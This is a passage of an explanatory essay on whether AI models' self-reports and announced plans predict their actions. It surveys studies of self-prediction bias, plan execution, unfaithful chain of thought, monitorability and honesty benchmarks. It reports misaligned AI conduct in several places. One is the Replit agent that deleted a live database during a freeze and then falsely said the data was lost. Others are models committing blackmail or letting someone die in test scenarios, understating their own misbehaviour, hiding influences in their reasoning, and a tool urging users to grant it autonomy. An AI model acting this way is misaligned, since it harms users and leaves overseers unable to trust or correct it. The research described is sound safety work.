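- breaking an airline's policy when a customer demands it
- handing that customer over to a human
- lying under pressure
- blackmail, leaks or letting someone die in invented workplace scenarios

The study has twelve model entries. Six are small or medium-sized models, and the other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning on and off.

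Blandfort and Pawar used exam questions from 57 subjects to measure, for each subject, how often a model abandoned a correct answer after the user insisted on another one. The model then predicted that rate for each subject. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, which is +1 if the two follow a straight rising line and 0 if they have no linear relation. A model that made the same prediction every time scored 0, because its predictions didn't distinguish riskier situations from safer ones. Llama 3.3 70B received this score when asked from a description, because it predicted that it would never give in on any subject.

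The averages over all nine evaluations were low:

| Who makes the prediction | Information given | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | description of the situation | +0.16 |
| The model, about itself | its measured rates in other situations | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | the same measured rates | +0.28 |
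| The model, about itself | the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | the exact test items | +0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself | the exact test items | +0.35 |
| Nobody: the average of other models' measured behaviour | none | +0.53 |

(Claude Sonnet 4 wasn't one of the twelve entries. The history comparison leaves out the workplace scenarios.)

Showing a model the exact items improves its predictions, but asking about AI agents in general works just as well, since the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is small enough to be chance. Blandfort and Pawar also compared the answers each model gave when shown the exact items with the behaviour of every model in the study. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with that of other models, a difference of only 0.02.

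A low correlation would mean little if there were nothing to predict, so the study includes two checks on this. One is a noise ceiling, c, the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could expect given that each measured rate comes from a limited number of runs. The other estimates how much of a model's behaviour is specific to that model. If r is the correlation between its behaviour and the average of other models, the specific share is

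1 − (r/c)².

For example, if r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. In the study, it was only about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. A model can't show much self-knowledge there. But the share reached about 0.97 in the airline tests, where models differed a lot, and the predictions were poor there too. (This is less damning than it sounds, because the models saw only the start of each airline conversation and had to predict what would happen many steps later.)

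Even when the final question was about AI agents in general, the description still addressed the model as "you", so the model may have imagined its own behaviour and reported that. Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the descriptions without "you". For predictions from exact items, the correlation was +0.37 when the final question was about the model itself and +0.38 when it was about AI agents in general. (These runs used fewer models and evaluations, so the figures aren't comparable with those in the table.) Blandfort and Pawar also found that the difference between a model's two answers didn't predict how the model departs from the average of other models.

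Another of their tests may help explain results like Binder's. They showed models exam questions and asked how well a named model would do. At first, each model seemed better at predicting its own performance, but its predictions about other models also matched its own performance better than theirs. Reading a question seems to trigger the same processing the model would use to answer it, which affects its prediction for any model. Even this pattern was unstable, and the apparent advantage in self-prediction disappeared in the final test data.

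In the one result that favours the models, predictions from exact items added a little information beyond the average behaviour of other models, with a partial correlation of +0.12. The gain came mainly from the tests of bias and of giving up correct answers. It might reflect self-knowledge, or a careful reading of the items that the other models' average doesn't capture.

### The flattering bias

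Models mostly make more flattering predictions when a question names them than when it asks about AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the rates they predicted for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they worked from a description and 9 points lower when they had the exact items. For exam accuracy, where a high score is good, naming the model raised the prediction.

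The bias is largest where a user would most want a warning. On the forbidden-tool test, models' predictions from a description were 42 points too low on average. Every model predicted essentially zero use of the forbidden tool in every situation, but most used it in some situations. In the workplace scenarios, models predicted almost no misconduct even after reading the complete instructions and emails, but measured rates reached 85% for some models in the scenario where someone's life was at stake.

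A model can more strongly deny that it will misbehave when the misconduct is described more explicitly. When Blandfort and Pawar spelled out that the points test measured whether a model picks a wrong answer for extra points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction that it would do so fell from 75% to 0%.

A possible reason, judging by the wording of the answers, is that models asked "would you" tend to state a policy, such as "I would not", and give a rate of exactly zero. When asked about AI agents in general, the same models estimate a frequency and discuss how such systems usually respond. A statement of policy may be honest but still predict behaviour poorly, and Blandfort and Pawar advise against treating "I would not" as reassurance. For anyone who has to ask a model, they recommend showing it the exact items and asking about AI agents in general. The answer will be about as accurate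 as one about the model itself, but less flattering.

The researchers added this comparison of the two questions after seeing the final test results, so it is descriptive. However, they had predicted before the test that models would underestimate their own harmful behaviour, and the results confirmed this.

### Larger models

The frontier models described themselves about as well as the smaller models did. On the four evaluations with enough variation to compare, their self-reports from a description scored 0.02 higher, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. With exact items, the frontier models scored +0.36 and the smaller models +0.32. Across all twelve entries, better exam performance went with better self-reports, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

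Turning on reasoning improved predictions from exact items for two of the three frontier models. It also improved their answers about AI agents in general, so they seem to have become better at working out how such systems behave, but not at identifying what is distinctive about themselves.

The study has several weaknesses. Some frontier models never misbehaved in the agent tests, which left nothing to predict. They may be safer or may have recognised that they were being tested. The researchers used only low reasoning effort and public evaluations, and each correlation used 7 to 33 situations. Three of the results specified in advance also failed to replicate in the final data. The general finding doesn't depend on any single correlation, but the scores for individual models and evaluations are uncertain.

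### Training a model on its own record

If models don't learn about themselves in ordinary training, developers could teach them. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of how often they answered yes to various kinds of question, then asked each model to predict its own bias towards agreeing in 40 categories it hadn't trained on. This bias is how much more often a model claims a trait when that means saying "yes" than when it means saying "no". It varies a lot between models, so general knowledge about AI is little help in predicting it.

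Fine-tuning improved all four models' predictions of their own behaviour. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the correlation between predictions and behaviour rose from −0.17 to +0.72. But fine-tuning adjusts the same parameters that produce the behaviour, so it also changed how the models answered. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated at +0.95 with its old behaviour and at +0.85 with its new behaviour, so it had partly learned to describe how it behaved before training. Gemma's behaviour hardly changed, so its predictions matched its old and new behaviour about equally well.

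Developers could measure the new behaviour and train the model again, hoping to reach a fixed point, where training on the record of its behaviour no longer makes that record out of date. Blandfort and Pawar ran only one round, so they don't show whether this would work. Their results also show that a gain in accuracy can overstate the gain in self-knowledge. On the bias test, Gemma's correlation rose by 0.41 after training. But the average of other models also became a better predictor of Gemma, by 0.12, because the training had made Gemma more typical, so only the remaining 0.29 can count as self-knowledge.

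Learning to predict rates for families of questions didn't consistently help the models predict their behaviour from exact items, or in most of the other evaluations. The researchers also repeated Binder's kind of training with 30,000 examples. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy in predicting properties of single replies rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and Qwen3-30B's rose from 34.2% to 70.2%. But the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its tendencies rose only from +0.18 to +0.19, and Qwen's from +0.13 to +0.20.

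As an explanation, Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that when a model reads a prompt, its internal activity already contains information about the reply it is about to give, so training only has to teach it to report that information. But they suggest that its activity during any one conversation doesn't represent how often it gives in to pressure across hundreds of them, so training can only teach it to associate certain kinds of question with certain rates, much as it might memorise facts about another model. They propose testing this by looking for a model's behavioural rates in its internal activity, which their study didn't examine.

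### Where self-reports do better

Some narrower results are more encouraging. Song and colleagues cite work by Jan Betley and others in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure". Such a strong and unusual habit may be easier to report than a slight tendency that varies with the situation. Models can also learn to estimate whether they will answer a factual question correctly, and a model may do this better for itself than another model can. Binder and colleagues describe the evidence for that advantage as mixed but generally positive, though it comes from models of about GPT-3's ability.

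Researchers have also studied whether a model's stated preferences predict what it does. Blandfort and Pawar cite several studies, including one from 2026 by Katarina Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, that found they can in particular settings. Other studies have found persistent gaps between stated preferences and behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar criticise both groups of studies for lacking a comparison with predictions made without consulting the model. If a model says it prefers helping with medical questions to writing insults, and then behaves accordingly, the statement was accurate, but anyone familiar with AI assistants could have made the same prediction.

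The form of the question also matters. When Blandfort and Pawar described two situations and asked a model in which one it would be more likely to misbehave, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at +0.22, compared with +0.04 when they asked for a rate. A model can answer the comparison without reporting any particular amount of misconduct. They also tried predicting behaviour without asking the models, by having another model invent similar situations and recording what the tested models did in them. This was expensive and usually worked poorly, with an average correlation of +0.14. But it gave the best predictions of blackmail and other serious misconduct in the workplace scenarios, at +0.56, compared with +0.18 for the models' own predictions from the exact text.

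## Do AI agents carry out the plans they announce?

AI agents often don't carry out the plans they announce unless other software makes them. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents write a plan and then act freely. The agents carried out every step in the announced order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the kind of task.

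A plan is easier to check than a prediction about a model's general tendencies, because it lists particular actions that someone can compare with a record of what the agent did. The comparison needs care, though, because an agent may have a good reason to drop a step, and an agent that follows its plan exactly may have based it on false assumptions.

### Comparing the plan with the actions

Oota and colleagues tested three models on four sets of tasks. ALFWorld consists of household chores in a simulated home, Mind2Web and WebArena of tasks on websites, and SWE-bench Verified of faults to fix in real software. Before starting, the agent declared one of four ways of organising its work:

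- predefined: a fixed list of steps, which stays the same even if a step fails
- sequential: one step at a time, with the remaining steps open to revision
- hierarchical: a goal divided into subgoals, which are divided further
- search: several competing plans, of which the agent keeps the best

The agent then wrote the plan, and a general-purpose executor called ReAct received it in its prompt. ReAct is a loop in which the model reasons, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. The loop does not force the model to follow the plan.

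A rule-based verifier compared each plan with the actions that followed. It ignored text that described no action and looked for an action of the right kind on the right object to match each remaining step. A run passed only if every step had a match, in the declared order, but extra actions in between were allowed. In one run, the plan was to take a mug from the countertop, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The agent visited two countertops before it picked up the mug, which the rules allowed.

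The table shows the share of runs that passed.

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for three of the benchmarks. It leaves out WebArena, where agents did better, and Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench. The WebArena figures are the least certain, because the range in the paper's text, 65.6–69.1%, differs from the figures in its table.

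Longer plans failed far more often. On Mind2Web, Qwen kept the order in 62.4% of runs when the plan had fewer than four steps, in 31.5% when it had four or five, in 17.9% when it had six or seven, and in 4.2% when it had more than ten. On ALFWorld, no model kept the order in more than 1.2% of runs when the plan had eight steps or more.

Some of this decline is arithmetic, since a run fails if even one step doesn't match the plan. An agent with an independent 80% chance of carrying out each step would complete a three-step plan 51% of the time and an eight-step plan 17% of the time. Agents can therefore have a low pass rate even if they carry out most of the steps they announce, but someone who approves a ten-step plan should still expect at least one step to be missed or done out of order.

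The verifier's judgments are also rough. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs by hand and agreed on 71 of them. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.35 out of 1. The verifier's agreement with the two people was 0.31 and 0.34, so it did about as well as another person would. People can reasonably disagree about whether a series of actions has completed a planned step such as "look around and identify the location of a pillow".

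### Enforcing the order

Oota and colleagues also built a separate executor for each way of organising the work. The model declares which way it will use, and a fixed rule sends the task to the matching executor, which controls the order in which the model works through the plan. The researchers didn't score whether the model followed that order because the executor enforces it, just as Terraform enforces a saved plan file.

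An agent can follow the order of its plan and still not finish it. Each run allowed at most 24 actions. On ALFWorld, agents completed the whole plan in 54–73% of tasks with the predefined executor and in 30–41% with the hierarchical one. DeepSeek's hierarchical plans for SWE-bench had nearly 14 parts on average, and the agent completed about two of them.

Enforcing the model's declared mode, by having the matching executor run it, improved results on some tasks. DeepSeek's success rate rose from 48% to 72% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 42% on SWE-bench, but stayed about the same on WebArena (47% and 46%).

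The abstract reports a larger rise on ALFWorld, from 48% to 92%. That figure comes from using the search executor for every task, whatever the model declared. This executor tries about three plans per task, resets the simulated home before each attempt, and has a judge pick the best result. The extra attempts explain only a little of the gain, since three ordinary runs without a plan, judged in the same way, succeeded 53% of the time. But the method requires a reset before each attempt, so the owner of a real folder could use it only on a copy.

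A plan that reads well is also a weak sign that the task will succeed. Another model scored the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 for quality, without seeing what happened next. Within each way of working, the correlation between a plan's score and its success was at most about 0.18. The plans that DeepSeek executed freely averaged 2.84 and succeeded 48% of the time, while its search plans averaged 2.53 and succeeded 91% of the time.

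### Good reasons to depart from a plan

If an agent plans to take a tomato from the fridge but finds the fridge empty, it should look somewhere else. The verifier counts a missing step as a failure whatever the reason, so its count includes sensible changes of plan as well as unexplained ones.

Oota and colleagues handled this differently in a separate measure, in which a model judged how much of the plan the agent completed. If the agent explicitly revised its remaining steps, the judge compared its later actions with the revised plan. A user can apply the same rule to an agent's log. A departure is easy to defend if the log shows an observation showing that the old step was impossible or pointless, then a new plan, then the new action. If the log shows only a different action, the user can't tell whether the agent had a reason for it.

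An agent's declared way of working also helps separate these cases. A sequential plan lets the agent change later steps, so it can fail the verifier and still do what it announced. An agent that declares a predefined plan commits to changing nothing, even after a surprise. DeepSeek and Qwen made enough predefined plans on Mind2Web and SWE-bench to measure this, and kept the order in only 26–30% of those runs. Some of the changes may have been wise, but they still contradicted what the agent had declared.

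Plans can also go wrong because they contain guesses. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which an agent has to fetch a coin from one of nine rooms. The agent knows which room holds the coin but not how the rooms connect. "Aggressive" methods guess the missing connections and plan the whole route at once. "Conservative" methods plan only over connections the agent has seen, and extend the plan after each successful stage.

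With the aggressive methods, a move took the agent to a different room from the one named in its plan in 809 of 3,953 rounds of planning. For example, an agent that plans to go east into room 2 might go east and arrive in room 5. It has carried out the step, but its announcement was false because it included a guess about the map. In 805 of those 809 rounds, the game rejected a later action in the same plan. With the conservative methods, a move led to a different room from the one planned in 100 of 2,693 plan segments.

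On short routes, conservative planning needed only slightly more calls to the model than aggressive planning. When the coin was two moves away and the model wrote the plan directly, aggressive planning averaged 2.93 calls and 1.93 failed attempts per problem, while conservative planning averaged 3.14 calls and 0.02 failed attempts. The aggressive methods did better when they received statistics about typical maps, such as that room 2 lies east of room 1 in 86% of them. On these short routes, their failed attempts fell to 0.83 and their calls to 1.83.

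Huang and colleagues found that models treated likely connections almost as facts. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes put a connection back into its description of the map after observing that it wasn't there. The statistics in this experiment were accurate, so the researchers didn't measure the effect of inaccurate ones.

Such a plan would be more trustworthy if it marked its guesses, much as Terraform marks values that it can't know yet.

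### When the planner and the actor disagree about the facts

Some systems use two models, a planner that sets subgoals and an actor that chooses the actions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* that the two models often interpret the current situation differently.

The experiments used Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and MiniGrid, a set of small worlds with keys and doors. At each handover, both models filled in the same form about the same observation, without seeing each other's answers. A mismatch means at least one answer differed. In one Sokoban puzzle, the actor misread a box's position as one column too far right. It pushed the box right twice instead of right and then up, and the box got stuck.

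Of the failed runs the researchers analysed, 85.0% contained at least one mismatch, and only 31.1% contained a subgoal that the actor didn't pursue. Mismatches occurred in 82.9% of the runs in which the actor pursued every subgoal. So an actor can follow its instructions as it understands them and still do something the planner didn't describe.

Using the same model for both roles doesn't remove the problem. Two copies of Claude Opus 5 disagreed at 26.5% of handovers, and two copies of GPT-5.6-sol at 41.6%. Much of the disagreement came from misreading screenshots. When the models received a text description instead, the rates fell to 9.6% and 2.5%.

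A long run has many chances for a mismatch, so the 85.0% figure doesn't show that mismatches caused the failures. Better evidence comes from experiments that changed the information given to the models. Li and colleagues gave the true state of the game to a GPT-5.6-sol planner and a GPT-5.6-terra actor. The mismatch rate fell from 61.9% to 7.3%, and success rose from 47.2% to 84.1%. Some of that gain presumably came from the better information rather than from agreement itself.

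In another experiment, the planner's subgoal was impossible because something blocked the way. GPT-5.6-sol handed the task back to the planner in only 0.4% of these cases when it relied only on what it saw, and in 94.5% when it was also given the relevant facts. An actor that misreads the situation is therefore unlikely to warn the planner that the plan can't work.

The researchers also tried a remedy that doesn't require the true state. Software compared the two forms, showed both models where the forms conflicted, and paused the game while the models discussed the conflicts. This raised the same pair's success rate on MiniGrid from 38.6% to 54.4%.

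### Choosing a move that the model reports as blocked

A single model's action can also conflict with its own description of the situation. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, in a fully visible grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. In three examples, the model had chosen to move in a direction that it correctly reported was blocked by a wall.

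Three examples show that this can happen, but not how often. The model also gave its reports in response to separate questions, so the fact about the wall may not have affected its choice of move.

To study the problem more widely, the researchers estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity, using small classifiers called probes. They also inferred from its choices how much value it placed on each position. They then defined the belief-action gap as

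R = V(best action) − V(action taken),

where V is the expected value of an action, given the estimated beliefs. R is zero if the model takes the action that its own estimated beliefs and values favour. Over 3,194 decisions, R averaged 0.467 when the researchers forced an immediate answer and 0.268 after the model had reasoned.

Reasoning seems to bring the model's action closer to the one that best fits its beliefs and values. The size of the effect is less certain, because the estimates of those beliefs and values are crude. After reasoning, the value estimates predicted only 45.2% of the model's choices among four moves in new states, and the probes identified the right square only 13.1% of the time.

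### The chain of thought as an announcement

A reader may treat an agent's chain of thought as the latest announcement of its plans. Most tests of its reliability, however, have measured whether the text reveals what produced an answer, rather than whether it correctly states what the agent will do next.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) describes experiments that nudged GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards particular answers, for example by arranging the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always (A). The models often switched to the favoured answer and wrote an argument for it, and accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers checked 426 explanations of biased answers and found only one that mentioned the nudge.

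*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar test on newer models. Researchers asked each question with and without a planted hint. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

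A model's chain of thought can leave out a hint the model used and still end with "so the answer is C" just before the model answers C. It then predicts the answer correctly but gives a false explanation for it. Similarly, someone asked to approve a deletion may learn which file the agent will delete but be misled about why. This matters because the reason often affects what the agent will do next time.

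A sum provides the clearest example. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the result, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The answer was right, and the method it described works, but the tracing suggests that it had used a different one. (The researchers traced the calculation through a simplified copy of the network, so their account is also incomplete.)

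To find out when a model settles on an action, Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. The preferred move usually stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. The text contained an explicit commitment to a move in 753 decisions. In 99.87% of these, the preference had settled before the commitment appeared, typically 523 tokens earlier. By the end of the reasoning, the forced choice matched the actual move in every decision tested.

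The model's written reasoning influences its action, even though the preference settles before the text states it. In another experiment from the same study, the model was given the beginning of its reasoning from a different decision, and its forced choice followed that text. These results come from one small model in a simple grid and may not hold for larger agents with longer tasks.

Task difficulty probably matters too. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that a chain of thought is more informative when the model can't do the task without it. The model then has to do part of the calculation in the text. A model can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, so its later description may have no connection to how it got the answer.

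Researchers call how well a reader of the chain of thought can detect important behaviour, such as breaking a rule, "monitorability". It can change between models. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Good results for an older model are therefore weak evidence about its successor, and a company that relies on reading chains of thought would have to repeat the tests for each release.

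### False beliefs and false statements

An agent may write that a backup exists when there isn't one. It may have wrong information, or it may be lying, in the sense that its statement conflicts with what it reports in other circumstances. Giving the agent better information fixes only the first problem.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues designed *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) to distinguish them. They first ask a model about a fact in several neutral ways, and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They then ask in a situation that creates pressure to say something else, for example by giving the model the role of a company's spokesperson. Comparing the statement with the belief measures honesty, and comparing the belief with the truth measures accuracy. Here is how the test would classify some answers about a backup that doesn't exist:

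| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| no backup | there is a backup | accurate belief, dishonest statement |
| there is a backup | there is a backup | false belief, honest statement |
| there is a backup | no backup | false belief, dishonest statement that happens to be true |

Larger models had more accurate beliefs in this test but weren't more honest. No model gave a clearly honest answer in more than 46% of cases, though many of the other answers were evasive rather than false. The situations were chosen to elicit lies, so models may lie much less often in ordinary use. A model's "belief" here means only the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it toward a different one.

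### The deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a network for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze, under which the agent was to change nothing without his permission. According to posts and screenshots he published, the agent ran a command that deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then wrote that the deletion couldn't be undone.

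Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable. He announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones and add a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything.

The agent's claim that the data was lost was false, as Lemkin discovered by trying the rollback himself. The record doesn't show whether the claim was a lie as the MASK benchmark defines one, because nobody had asked the agent the same question neutrally beforehand. It may have generated a plausible sentence about deleted databases without checking whether this one could be restored. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". That was also a learned verbal report, produced in the same way as the false claim, so it is poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

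## When is a program's account of its next action a reason to trust it?

A program's account of its next action is a reason to trust it only if the account would probably have been different had the action been harmful. Someone also has to understand the account and be able to stop the action in time. One way to give people time to do this is to let the program describe actions but never take them.

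### Programs that only advise

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) proposed that very powerful AI systems recommend actions and leave users to carry them out. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and the Singularity Institute was a charity concerned with risks from AI. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. He called this kind of program a tool. He wrote that tools and agents both first calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely effects and some good alternatives, while an agent carries out the action.

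Terraform's plan command is a tool in Karnofsky's sense because it reports proposed changes without making them, unlike the apply command. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate calculation from execution in nearly all modern software. He also saw no reason to expect a tool's summary to be deceptive, because the tool isn't instructed to use the summary to maximise anything.

Some people objected that a tool might have to act to collect data. Karnofsky replied that it can treat its data as fixed and recommend collecting more. This is safer, but a program that isn't allowed to collect data itself must either guess at what it doesn't know, like the agents that planned routes through rooms they hadn't seen, or wait for a person to collect the data.

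Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied that a lot of software already acts without asking. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He also thought Karnofsky had underestimated how hard it is to produce a useful summary. The full reason for a pawn move by the chess computer Deep Blue was a search through billions of possible continuations. If a program proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, a biologist can read every letter and still not know how the protein will fold.

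Developers could require the program to choose plans that people understand. The program would then need a measure of understanding, and Yudkowsky warned that pursuing such a measure can go wrong. For example, if the file cleaner scored each plan by how closely the owner's expectations would match the result, "delete everything" would score very well, because no plan is easier to understand.

### Plans that are too long to read

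If a plan lists 5,000 deletions and the owner spends ten seconds on each, she needs nearly 14 hours to read it. She could instead check 100 deletions at random. If 5% of the deletions are mistakes, she has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. But if the only mistake is the deletion of her thesis, her chance of finding it is 2%.

The length matters less if she can say exactly what she is worried about, because that can be checked without following the program's reasoning. A short script can search all 5,000 lines for files in her thesis folder, and if the cleaner declares that it won't touch that folder, the operating system can enforce the declaration. The DNA sequence is harder to check because no simple search will show whether the protein works, but a laboratory can make the protein and test it on cells.

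A program's summary of its plan saves time, but it may omit an important disadvantage or present the plan in the most attractive light. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern repeats this warning from the researcher Stuart Armstrong and adds that the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers.

### The pressure to remove the human step

Gwern mainly argues that tools tend to give way to agents. One reason is that waiting for human approval limits speed. If approval takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. People may also come to contribute little as programs improve. In "advanced chess", where people play with a program's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. According to Gwern, by around 2007 victories increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing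 program could exploit, including clicks on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a program that can act can choose which data to collect and can test its own guesses. An agent can always decline to act, so it should never do worse than a tool. This assumes the agent has already learned when to do nothing, and it may do a lot of damage while learning that.

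A tool may also advise its user to give it more freedom. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a user's resources include the AI system itself, which may be unusually good at getting things done. The best plan the tool can find may therefore be for the user to let it act as an agent.

Reviewing plans can still be useful, even if people may stop doing it for these reasons. A trading firm can't wait for someone to approve every order, but a company about to delete its customer database can easily wait ten minutes, and would lose far more from a mistake than from the delay.

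### What a "harmless" report is worth

Suppose the owner can't check an agent's plan and has only its report that an action is harmful or harmless. On average, 2% of the agent's proposed actions are harmful. It admits the harm in 60% of those cases and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. For 10,000 proposed actions, the expected numbers are:

| | Reported as harmful | Reported as harmless | Total |
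|---|---|---|---|
| Actually harmful | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Actually harmless | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 218 | 9,782 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,782 actions the program reports as harmless, 80 are harmful. The chance that an action is harmful is therefore about 0.8% after a "harmless" report, compared with 2% before any report and about 55% after a warning.

An agent that always reported "harmless" would be right 98% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the agent in the table, but the risk after each report would stay at 2%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how useful the reports are.

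Bayes' rule gives the general relation:

odds of harm after a "harmless" report = odds of harm before × P("harmless" if harmful) / P("harmless" if harmless).

In the example, the odds are (2/98) × (0.40/0.99), or about 1 to 121. The second fraction measures how much the report changes the odds. For an agent that always reports "harmless", that fraction is 1, so the report doesn't change the odds.

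Whether a risk of 0.8% is acceptable depends on what the owner could lose. Suppose a harmless action is worth $1 to her. Without a report, approving an action benefits her on average only if the loss from a harmful one would be less than $49. That limit rises to about $121 after a "harmless" report and falls to 82 cents after a warning. A "harmless" report could therefore change her decision about a file worth $100, but it doesn't justify risking her thesis.

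The risk also adds up over a long task. If an agent takes 100 actions, reports all of them as harmless, and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 55%.

### Rewards and track records

The agent's figures may change if developers reward it for getting its actions approved. Users mostly approve actions they believe are harmless, so training favours "harmless" reports whether or not they are true. Suppose that after such training the agent flags only 10% of harmful actions and wrongly flags about 0.1% of the others. A "harmless" report then leaves a 1.8% risk of harm, hardly lower than with no report. The agent's rare warnings are right 67% of the time, up from 55%, because it now gives so few false alarms.

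Rewarding approval can also change which actions the agent proposes. It might propose safer ones, as the developers hope, or ones whose harm users don't notice, since both earn approval. Karnofsky's argument that a tool has no reason to deceive therefore depends on how developers produce its summaries. The argument is convincing for a cleaner that prints file names, but much less so for a language model trained on users' ratings of its answers. Instead of rewarding approval, developers could run the actions on a copy of the folder and reward the agent for reporting the results correctly.

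A good track record can also mislead if it includes few harmful cases. Suppose the 60% figure comes from a test of 1,000 actions, of which 20 were harmful and the agent admitted 12. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 36% to 81%. The risk after a "harmless" report could then be from about 0.4% to 1.3%, even if future actions resemble those in the test.

New situations may not resemble those in the track record. Gwern notes that data from routine use leave large gaps, because people avoid the most catastrophic mistakes and those situations never get recorded. Suppose that in long, unfamiliar tasks 10% of the agent's actions are harmful, and it reports only 20% of those as harmful, still with 1% false alarms. An action it reports as harmless then has about an 8.2% chance of being harmful, ten times the risk estimated from the track record. This concern is realistic for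 language models, since they predicted almost no misconduct in the workplace scenarios where some of them often misbehaved.

### Forecasts and intentions

When an action differs from the account given beforehand, the mistake may be in the action rather than the account. *Intention* (Anscombe, 1957) illustrates this with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective should correct the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the shopper should change what is in the basket. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit", according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998).

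When a program says "I will delete three temporary files," it could be making a forecast or stating an intention. Anscombe distinguished the two by how the speaker would justify the statement. A forecast calls for evidence, such as what the speaker usually does, while an intention calls for a reason to act, such as that the disk is full. She also noted that a stated intention can turn out false because the speaker lied or because the speaker failed to carry it out.

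A person can intend to do one thing and predict that she will do the opposite. For example, she may sincerely intend to keep her temper at a meeting but know from experience that she will probably lose it.

Suppose a file-cleaning program lists three files and deletes four. If the list was a forecast and the program was supposed to delete the fourth file, the programmer should correct the code that makes the list. If the owner approved the list as a limit, the programmer should correct the code that deletes files. Terraform's speculative plan is more like a forecast, and its saved plan is more like an approved list. The owner can decide which code to correct, so it doesn't matter here whether software really has intentions.

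A program's forecast of its next action is trustworthy if similar forecasts have usually been right, while a stated intention is trustworthy if the program has usually kept to such statements or if other software enforces them. A language model's "I would not do that" may be a poor forecast, but the owner can still use it as a standard for judging what the model does.

Developers who confuse accurate self-prediction with trustworthiness could train an agent badly. If they penalise every mismatch between its announcements and its actions, the agent can avoid the penalty by carrying out a mistaken announcement. For example, an agent that has mistakenly announced that it will delete someone's thesis should not delete it, but this training would penalise it for holding back.

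### Expecting a result without foreseeing the steps

As the work on Vingean reflection suggests, people can sometimes trust a program without any account of its next action. But a beginner who expects a strong chess program to beat her has to know that its goal is to win. If someone had set the same program to lose, its moves might be just as hard to foresee, but she should expect to win.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a similar argument about AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. They agree that safety doesn't require predicting every move, but argue that knowing a system's goal already requires predicting its behaviour. Their argument depends on what a goal is:

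- If a goal is a summary of what the system tends to do, knowing the goal means knowing its behaviour.
- If the system learns its goal in training, someone has to find out what it learned. A robot trained to find a red square in a labyrinth may have learned to prefer red ground, and may start painting the floor red once it has access to paint.
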